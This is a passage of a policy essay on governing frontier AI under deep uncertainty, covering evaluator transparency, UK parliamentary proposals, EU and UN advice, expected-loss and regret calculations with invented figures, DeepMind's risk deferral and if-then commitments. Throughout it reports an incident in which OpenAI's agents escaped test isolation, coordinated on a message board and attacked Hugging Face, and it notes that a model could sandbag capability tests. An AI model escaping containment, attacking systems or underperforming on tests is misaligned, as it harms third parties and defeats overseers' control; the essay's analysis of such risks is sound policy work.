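Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. She thinks the most urgent need is to produce more evidence, and that much of the debate after July was wrong to start with whether outsiders could verify companies' promises and safety arguments. Companies make few claims about loss of control that are precise enough to prove or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

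She expects three benefits from making it public. Companies would learn how their rivals handle practical problems such as monitoring, details that are hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry could help set safety standards. They would probably balance speed and safety differently from company employees, because they would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but would gain much less from faster progress. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

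Cotra accepts that this will never be complete. Her own team did not publish the instructions it gave to the AI agents that helped with the Hugging Face analysis. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI also let the investigators quote only thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others.

Anthropic said it made its November redactions because the information could help other developers go faster, and this reason is harder to dismiss. Cotra's first benefit depends on companies learning from one another, but they could also learn how to make their models more capable. Sharing evidence about monitoring should mostly improve safety, but evidence about how AI speeds up research may also help competitors go faster, which would leave governments with less time. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping such information secret, and outsiders cannot tell which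 reason explains a particular redaction.

A company could give the full evidence to a government and a redacted version to the public, as Casper and colleagues proposed in 2025. This would address Anthropic's stated concern and let officials check whether each redaction was justified. It would provide less of what Cotra wants, because independent scientists still could not check the reasoning or the evaluators.

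Evaluators currently depend on companies' goodwill. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of serious incidents. They would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for signs of similar behaviour. A company can refuse all of this, and California's suit, filed less than three months after the Hugging Face investigation appeared, may make other companies more reluctant to let investigators in. A legal right of access, which British MPs were by then asking for, would solve that problem.

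### The Commons committee's ten gaps

On 4 September, soon after the attack, Chi Onwurah, chair of Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient and whether existing rules on reporting such incidents were adequate.

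Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for immediate action on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. The committee's decision was easier in one respect, because it had heard evidence of harms people were already suffering, such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners, and did not have to rely on forecasts.

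The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the more uncertain risks. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded to their evidence, followed by the AI Security Institute and government officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

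The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its conclusions in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November, five weeks after that first hearing. The MPs praise the AI Security Institute but point out that it is not a regulator. It relies on companies' cooperation, so it is not guaranteed to see a model before release or hear about an incident. No action is required when the institute and a company assess a model differently. The MPs identify ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

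| Gap | What closing it would mainly do |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Set the point at which the state acts |
| Statutory power to obtain access to models | Produce evidence |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Produce evidence |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Restrict developers |
| Safety evidence before release | Produce evidence and move the burden of proof |
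| Mandatory incident reporting | Produce evidence |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Restrict developers |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Restrict developers |
| Liability and redress | Compensate victims and reward caution |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Produce evidence |

Half of the list is evidence-seeking policy. The rest goes well beyond California's law, most importantly by giving the government a way to act on what it learns.

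The MPs want developers to show that a model is safe before it reaches the public, a requirement that resembles the safety cases in the 2025 Report. They also want incident reporting to be compulsory. California's reporting law did not cover the July attack, which suggests that the definition of an incident will matter as much as the duty to report.

The British MPs also want the government to be able to restrict or halt deployment. Together with agreed thresholds and evidence before release, this power would amount to an if-then commitment in law. California lets a company choose its own danger level and response, but the MPs think the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

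A power to control deployment would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents attacked during a test. The committee's proposed controls on internal use and containment address that problem more directly, but Britain would struggle to enforce them because companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. The government could keep an unsafe product off the British market, but it might not be able to inspect a test in California. An open-weight model would be harder to keep out, since anyone can download it.

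This is one reason the committee thinks five approaches may be necessary rather than a single law: rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention on AI safety. It also wants regulation to become more flexible as the technology changes, which would reduce the risk of early rules becoming entrenched.

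The MPs' summary does not present this as an evidence dilemma, though they face the same choice. They hardly discuss whether early rules could be ineffective or harmful. They respond to worries about cost by arguing that regulation will help the economy, because people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. They cite estimates that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Those estimates do not measure how much regulation would increase the use of AI, or how much a badly designed rule would reduce it.

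### The government's position

Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He announced no new measure in the letter.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further when he gave evidence to a committee of MPs on 30 November. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham proposed four principles: humans should control AI at every level, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should be a force for good. He suggested that the experts might work inside the AI companies.

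Burnham quoted a letter he had received from the AI Security Institute the day before. The institute believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said it remained "highly uncertain". This fits the description of deep uncertainty, and researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, have written a guide to making decisions under it. Burnham treated the warning as a reason to begin setting limits without waiting for the AI Security Institute to become more certain.

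He also had some firmer evidence. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the increase could come from victims becoming better at recognising or reporting such attacks. But such a rise is hard to ignore, and a government that waited for a full explanation could lose valuable time.

The principles cover some of the committee's gaps, particularly incident reporting and independent verification, but they include no legal power to stop a release. When Byrne asked whether companies would accept them, given that Anthropic had just redacted much of METR's evidence, Burnham said he had been speaking directly to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. This support is useful, but a company can favour intervention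 in general and still resist a rule that makes it disclose a particular document.

Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, published in December. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. He was therefore holding back to coordinate with other countries, not because evidence was lacking, which fits the 2026 Report's point that better evidence would not remove every obstacle. Common rules would reach the American and Chinese developers that Parliament cannot. But if the talks fail or take several years, Britain will still have no law on the most advanced systems. It could meanwhile require companies that sell AI in Britain to report incidents, since that would not prevent a later international agreement.

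### Advice to the United Nations and the European Union

The United Nations' scientific panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, a week before the agents set up their message board. The report comes closest to using the dilemma framing, unsurprisingly, since Bengio co-chairs the panel. In it, the panel warns that evidence may become clear too late, which is one half of the dilemma. News coverage also stressed the need to keep pace. Moon (2026), in *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, reported the panel's view that AI is neither inherently good nor bad but needs better safeguards.

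The European Commission received joint advice on 16 November from its chief scientific advisers and its independent ethics group. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the two groups argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. They offer a way of dealing with the evidence dilemma, although their abstract does not name it. Lower-risk uses of AI could go ahead more quickly, while systems that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to withdraw would first need stronger testing and human oversight.

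The advisers also want the EU to avoid weakening its existing laws and to stay vigilant "in the face of external pressures". The EU had postponed most of its duties for high-risk systems less than four months before this advice. The advisers recommend continuous monitoring, independent evaluation and reports of both incidents and near misses. Near-miss reports are especially useful when the harm might be irreversible, because they let people learn from a failure before anyone suffers its full consequences.

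A group with many Chinese members reached similar conclusions that month. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) match the timing of a response to the kind of harm. They recommend a prompt response to harm that is frequent and spreads quickly. Governments have time to monitor harm that builds up slowly, as in employment, and adjust. If harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and the capability thresholds and means of shutdown should be ready in advance.

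Qiao and colleagues also compared how well 24 countries had prepared, using public information through August 2026. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most of these governments would therefore have had no reliable way to learn of an attack like the one in July unless the company or its victim came forward.

| Adviser | Date in 2026 | Use of the dilemma | Main answer |
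|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 1 July | Uses one half of it: evidence may come too late | Better safeguards |
| EU science and ethics advisers | 16 November | Faces the same choice without naming it | More caution where AI is high-risk or hard to withdraw |
| House of Commons committee | 18 November | Faces the same choice without naming it | Legal duties and a power to halt deployment |
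| World Internet Conference group | November | Faces the same choice without naming it | Tests and thresholds in advance where harm is hard to reverse |

Sorting risks by how reversible they are lets officials decide where to be careful without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. But the advice from the EU groups and the World Internet Conference focuses on what should happen before deployment. OpenAI's agents did their damage earlier, during a test of their capabilities. Precautions for the most capable agents would have to begin when a developer first trains and tests them.

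## Deciding when the probabilities are unknown

Sorting risks by how reversible they are helps officials decide where to be careful, but not how much to spend. The usual method for that is to multiply the chance of a harm by its size. If a flood has a 1% chance each year of doing £50 million of damage, the expected loss is £500,000 a year, and a wall that would prevent it is worth building if it costs less than that a year. This method works for floods because there are long records from which to estimate the chance, but it doesn't work for AI catastrophes because there are no such records.

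Researchers call it deep uncertainty when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes that matter. Averaging the estimates doesn't help much. If one adviser puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 10%, neither believes the average of about 5%.

### Making society harder to damage

Three researchers, with support from the Quebec institute Mila, have written a short guide for policymakers who must decide without knowing the probabilities. The OECD post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* introduced the guide on 4 December 2026, after AI agents from several companies had escaped their test environments. The post, which presents its writers' views and not the OECD's, starts from the evidence dilemma. It notes that people may know AI can help with certain hacking tasks but be unable to estimate how many more cyberattacks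 an economy will suffer.

The guide recommends putting less effort into finding the best policy for a predicted future and more into making society resilient. Governments would reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and keep their ability to adapt as they learn more. For instance, a health ministry worried about AI-assisted attacks on hospitals could pay for overdue software updates, separate the hospitals' networks so that an attack on one does not reach the rest, and avoid contracts that tie hospitals to a single AI supplier for years. The ministry does not need to know how many attacks AI will cause before taking these steps, because criminals also attack hospitals without AI.

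Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust estimates of existential risk, also favour resilience because it is worth having whichever estimate is right. People who disagree about the danger can therefore still agree on funding for hospitals. RAND also supports resilience on economic grounds, because the value of AI to a country depends on how much of the benefit is left after accidents, misuse and wider disruption.

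Resilience is much less useful against irreversible harm, because the ability to adapt doesn't help if the first failure is final. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) calls for more investment in responding to failures, but accepts that prevention still comes first in expected-value calculations for existential risk. Some of the guide's approach would still help, such as keeping AI agents away from a power grid's controls, which reduces vulnerability before anything goes wrong. But relying on resilience alone would leave a government badly prepared for the dangers it knows least about, even if it were well prepared for fraud and cyberattacks.

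A hospital can always be a little more secure, so the ministry also has no obvious point at which to stop spending on security. Without some idea of how likely an attack is and how large it would be, the ministry cannot say when the next £1 million would do more good elsewhere.

The OECD post recommends learning from other fields. Mengesha finds that nuclear safety, public health and infrastructure protection all rely on arrangements made before a crisis. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for reporting warning signs of an outbreak, even while scientists are uncertain. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, so that officials in different countries don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. In the United States, a lead agency for each critical sector brings together the companies that own and run its infrastructure.

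AI would be harder to fit into such a system. Its harms cross categories, as when a cyberattack disables a biology laboratory's safety controls. The older systems also took decades to build trust and common procedures. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* points out that AI risk changes faster than most other risks because a new model arrives every few months. The nuclear agency's vocabulary may still be the most useful precedent, because California's definition of an incident left out the July attack.

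### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision-making is a procedure for finding policies that work across a range of futures. It came out of RAND in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall that they were working separately on problems such as climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes was studying how imperfect computer models could help prepare for the next war instead of the last one.

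*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed that analysts ask which actions today would be consistent with people's long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. In this method, people suggest a strategy and a computer tests it against a very large number of plausible futures. The analysts look for futures in which the strategy does badly, improve it and test it again. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) says that the computing is meant to improve decisions, and that seeking better predictions can be dangerous in a fast-changing world.

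An engineer who relied on a forecast to protect a city from rising seas would build a wall for the most likely sea level. Another, who tested the plan against many sea levels, might build a lower wall on foundations strong enough to carry a higher one. The second wall would cost more than the first if the forecast were right, but much less if the sea rose further.

Mengesha applies the method to advanced AI and describes two ways planning that starts with a forecast can fail. People may do nothing because they can't agree on the assumptions, or they may settle on a forecast and adopt a plan that doesn't work when the forecast proves wrong. Governor Newsom risked the first failure when he vetoed SB 1047 and asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis". The European Union's compute threshold illustrates the second, because it did not account for the gains from letting models reason for longer.

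The method has limits. Climate analysts can use physical models to generate their futures, but nobody has an equally good model of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Analysts can also test a plan only against futures they have thought of, which in effect gives every other future a probability of zero. Few analysts would have included a future in which 1,200 agents set up a message board, for example.

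### An invented example

A small example, with invented figures, shows how a government could compare its options. Suppose that a new AI capability may be dangerous. If the danger is real, it will do harm worth 200, in whatever unit of money the government uses. The government has three options:

- **Act now.** This costs 10 whether or not the danger is real, and prevents 60% of the harm.
- **Wait.** The government spends 10 only if the danger proves real, but by then its measures prevent only 20% of the harm.
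- **Seek evidence.** The government spends 2 now on testing and reporting rules, and another 10 if they reveal the danger. It then acts sooner than if it had waited, and prevents 50% of the harm.

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. The expected loss is the money spent plus the harm that remains:

- act now: 10 + (0.4 × 200)*p* = 10 + 80*p*
- wait: 10*p* + (0.8 × 200)*p* = 170*p*
- seek evidence: 2 + 10*p* + (0.5 × 200)*p* = 2 + 110*p*

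| Probability of danger | Act now | Wait | Seek evidence | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8 | 1.7 | 3.1 | Wait |
| 5% | 14 | 8.5 | 7.5 | Seek evidence |
| 10% | 18 | 17 | 13 | Seek evidence |
| 25% | 30 | 42.5 | 29.5 | Seek evidence |
| 50% | 50 | 85 | 57 | Act now |

Seeking evidence is best when *p* is between about 0.03 and 0.27. An adviser who puts the danger at 5% and one who puts it at 25% would therefore both recommend seeking evidence, though advisers who put it at 1% and 50% would still disagree about what to do.

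If nobody can give even a rough probability, the government can compare regrets. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been, once everyone knows whether the danger was real. A cautious government picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Choice | Loss if there is no danger | Loss if the danger is real | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
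| Act now | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 170 | 80 |
| Seek evidence | 2 | 112 | 22 |

This rule recommends acting now, because the most the government can then regret is having spent 10 on a danger that did not exist. But it gives the same answer however unlikely the danger is. At a probability of one in a thousand, acting now has an expected loss of about 10, compared with 0.17 for waiting. The rule would also recommend preparing for the alien invasion that Narayanan and Kapoor mention, if the figures were similar. Somebody therefore has to decide first which dangers are plausible enough to consider, and that decision is a rough judgement of probability.

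### Which facts change the answer

The result depends heavily on the invented figures. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Best choice by largest regret | Probabilities at which seeking evidence has the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Act now | 3% to 27% |
| Acting now costs 40 | Seek evidence | Above 3% |
| Late action prevents 60% of the harm | Wait | None |
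| Tests miss a real danger half the time | Act now | 7% to 13% |
| The harm is 2,000 | Act now | 0.3% to 4% |
| If there is no danger, the government drops its early measure after spending 1 | Act now | None |

Entrenchment can raise the cost of acting now, because a bad rule stays in force. If the cost rises from 10 to 40, the largest regrets become 40 for acting now, 58 for waiting and 2 for seeking evidence. The recommendation changes from acting now to seeking evidence once the cost passes 16. The dilemma therefore depends heavily on whether early laws become entrenched. Colorado and the European Union haven't settled that question, because both changed their laws before the main duties began.

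If the government can instead drop a needless measure at a loss of only 1, acting now has a lower expected loss than seeking evidence, whatever the probability. Anthropic's biology classifiers were closer to this case than a law would be, since the company could loosen them within months. But the government has to find out that the measure is needless, which is harder for most AI dangers than it was for swine flu.

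Waiting is best if late action works as well as early action. It costs less than acting now whenever the probability of danger is below 1, because the government saves 10 if the danger is not real and loses nothing by the delay if it is. Late action may work roughly as well for some effects on jobs, but it cannot for harm that is sudden and final.

Evidence is useful only if it is accurate and somebody acts on it. If tests miss half of all real dangers, and the government acts on those as late as if it had waited, the range of probabilities in which seeking evidence is best shrinks by more than two-thirds. If officials do nothing with the evidence until the harm appears, they have spent 2 and gained nothing. At a probability of 10%, seeking evidence has to prevent at least 30% of the harm to be as good as waiting, which is a demanding standard for a disclosure law such as California's SB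 53.

The size of the harm matters too, and a government can study it without knowing the probability. If the harm is 2,000, acting now has the lowest expected loss once the danger is more than about 4% likely. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* that the US government has for years required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The estimates would be rough, but they could still show whether advisers who disagree about the probability need to resolve their disagreement before the government can act.

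### Which risks to defer

How well late action works depends on how much warning people get. Google DeepMind has built its approach around this question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) describes how the company plans to deal with artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The paper illustrates this level of capability with a system that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

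For most risks, Shah and colleagues prefer to release a technology in stages, watch for problems and then tighten the safeguards. They warn that premature rules can backfire, citing airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But they reject the staged approach for "severe harm", meaning an incident serious enough to significantly harm humanity, because waiting for the first one would be too dangerous. For example, Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation.

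Preparing for every imaginable severe harm would waste a lot of effort, so they divide these risks into two groups. If researchers can foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise, they should work on safeguards now. If a risk depends on advances that researchers cannot yet foresee, they should put off that work, because later evidence may show that the worry was unfounded, and safeguards are much easier to design for a capability that people understand.

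| Possible development | DeepMind's decision in 2025 |
|---|---|
| People misuse a model's dangerous abilities | Work on it now |
| An AI agent knowingly acts against its developer's intentions | Work on it now |
| AI does AI research in much the way that people do | Work on it now |
| An AI system edits its own parameters | Defer |
| A model's goals change as it learns while in use | Defer, but keep measuring how well AI learns this way |
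| Superintelligence brings abilities nobody has yet considered | Defer |

The July attack gives this sorting some support. Shah and colleagues had already recommended treating a model as an untrusted insider and strengthening its isolation before it could copy itself elsewhere. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's isolation failed. Researchers had foreseen this kind of danger in time, but the safeguards still failed, so sorting a risk correctly does not ensure that every developer will be ready for it.

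Deferral is safe only if a deferred risk becomes visible before it does harm. Shah and colleagues therefore assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps unless developers also put in much more computing power, data or research effort. They can tolerate some surprises, as long as these are rare enough for developers to handle, no model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step, and any sudden gain affects one narrow skill rather than all skills at once.

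The evidence they cite mostly supports this assumption. Large jumps have been rare in other technologies that many people were trying to improve. In one study, researchers predicted scores on broad AI benchmarks from models trained with a tenth of the computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Errors that large don't obscure the general trend, but they could easily put a model's predicted score on the wrong side of a safety threshold.

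### When progress speeds up

The continuity assumption does not limit how fast capabilities can rise in calendar time. If AI systems do more of the research, more research gets done each month, and capabilities can rise very quickly without violating the assumption. Shah and colleagues accept this. This possibility also makes the assumption hard to disprove, since someone can attribute almost any surprise to the extra work that AI did.

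They use a simple economic model to ask how far this could go. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *c*. Efficiency then grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *θc*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>*λ* − *β* + 1</sup>

Here *λ* measures how much extra research effort helps, *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and *θ* is a constant. If *λ* is larger than *β*, each improvement in the AI researchers brings the next one proportionally sooner, and growth keeps accelerating even with no new computers. Shah and colleagues report an estimate of 0.83 for *λ*/*β* in computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be on either side of 1. Estimates for several other kinds of software were mostly above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments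 need, so it overestimates growth.

The evidence from 2026 is more direct. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. To illustrate how this could affect deferral, consider a second invented example in which researchers can foresee a danger one year ahead at the old pace and need nine months to develop a safeguard.

| Pace of AI progress | Time until the danger arrives | Speed-up that safety research needs |
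|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 12 months | None |
| 1.3 times | About 9 months | Almost none |
| 2 times | 6 months | 1.5 times |
| 3 times | 4 months | 2.25 times |

Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety research about as much as other AI research, at least for the foreseeable future, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets. If they are right, developers can still defer the more distant risks. But METR failed to get useful new evaluations from AI models, which is some reason to doubt their forecast.

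The 2026 evidence makes it much harder to meet the condition that safety research keeps pace, though it does not refute the other condition, the continuity assumption. Nobody has published a measurement of safety research comparable to METR's estimate for capabilities. The rule is also safer for a developer than for a government, because DeepMind can see its own test results as they come in, while outside reviews such as METR's can appear months later. A legislature that deferred the same risks would therefore need to start preparing sooner.

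### If-then commitments as a way to decide

An if-then commitment lets people agree on a plan while they disagree about a probability. Suppose one official thinks that AI agents will never copy themselves to outside servers, and another expects it within a year. Both can support a rule that suspends a developer's tests if an agent does this, because they need to agree only on how serious the event would be. Such a commitment could also make DeepMind's deferrals safer, if the company named in advance the test result that would move a risk from the second list to the first.

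The method fails if nobody notices the trigger or if the harm follows too quickly for anyone to respond. A model that deliberately does badly on a capability test could appear to be below a threshold it has passed. A prepared response might have stopped OpenAI's agents before the July attack, but only if somebody had been watching the agents' message board.

Mengesha thinks companies' existing commitments are too isolated from one another and proposes a registry of planned responses. An independent panel would choose a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself to another server but cannot improve itself. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans to look for gaps. It might discover that a developer was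 counting on a cloud provider to cut off a runaway agent, while the provider planned to wait for a court order. A company could also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

Part of the case for the registry comes from experiments on climate cooperation. Players could avoid a catastrophe if together they invested enough. When they did not know the exact danger threshold, their investment collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Mengesha's explanation is that each player expected less from the others. Publishing everyone's plans might restore some confidence, but the threshold would remain uncertain, so these experiments don't show that a registry would work.

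Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague. A precise trigger exposes their compromises and limits what managers can do under pressure from competitors. A condition can loosen safeguards as well as tighten them. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. If every company had such a clause, one careless developer could release all the others from their promises.

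### Adaptive rules for public bodies

Governments also use AI themselves. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, April 2026) applies the evidence dilemma to ministries, courts, regulators and similar bodies. Xavier argues that these bodies cannot wait for definitive proof of every risk, but that speculative claims do not justify broad restrictions. They should act on the best evidence they have, say openly what they do not know, and revise their rules as they learn. These arrangements should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates, because OECD forecasters could not rule out any of these up to 2030.

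A benefits agency that wants AI to flag possible fraud could apply the framework's six parts. Its staff would track what the model can do. They would classify the use by type of risk, by how sensitive the field is, and by how easily they could reverse a mistake. For example, the agency can restore a payment it stopped wrongly, but the family may have lost its home by then. The agency would set triggers in advance, so that a pattern of errors automatically led to stricter human review or suspended the system. It would also use several overlapping safeguards, plan how people's jobs and responsibilities would change, and review the whole arrangement every three or six months.

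The fixed review usefully supplements an if-then rule, which does nothing until somebody observes the trigger. It also gives officials a reason to re-examine a rule when no company is complaining about it. But Xavier synthesized the framework from other research and acknowledges that the article does not test it.

Adaptive rules can place a heavy burden on companies. A firm that sells the same software to twenty agencies may face twenty sets of triggers, each open to change every few months. Large suppliers can employ people to track the changes, while small ones may leave the market. Frequent revision also makes investing in compliance risky, since next year's rule may require something different. A government could limit these problems by fixing the main duties for several years and letting agencies revise only the tests and thresholds.

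The burden on weak agencies may be worse. Mengesha warns that monitoring needs steady funding, good data and specialist staff, and that without them it becomes occasional check-ins that give no early warning. Colorado funded a fraction of a post for its new law, which would not be enough for an office to review many AI systems every quarter.

Small agencies also have too little data for a trigger to work reliably. In an invented example, an agency checks 40 of its AI system's decisions each quarter and suspends the system if three or more (over 5%) are wrong. A system with a true error rate of 3% should pass, but it would fail by chance in about 12% of quarters and at least once in about 39% of years. A system with a true error rate of 8% should fail, but it would pass about 37% of the time. False alarms make staff distrust the trigger and press for a looser one, while missed failures let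 harm build up. If ten agencies used the same software and pooled their checks, giving 400 decisions a quarter, both kinds of error would fall to about 1%. A shared monitoring team would therefore serve small agencies better than ten separate ones, provided that it also looked for problems that affect only one agency.
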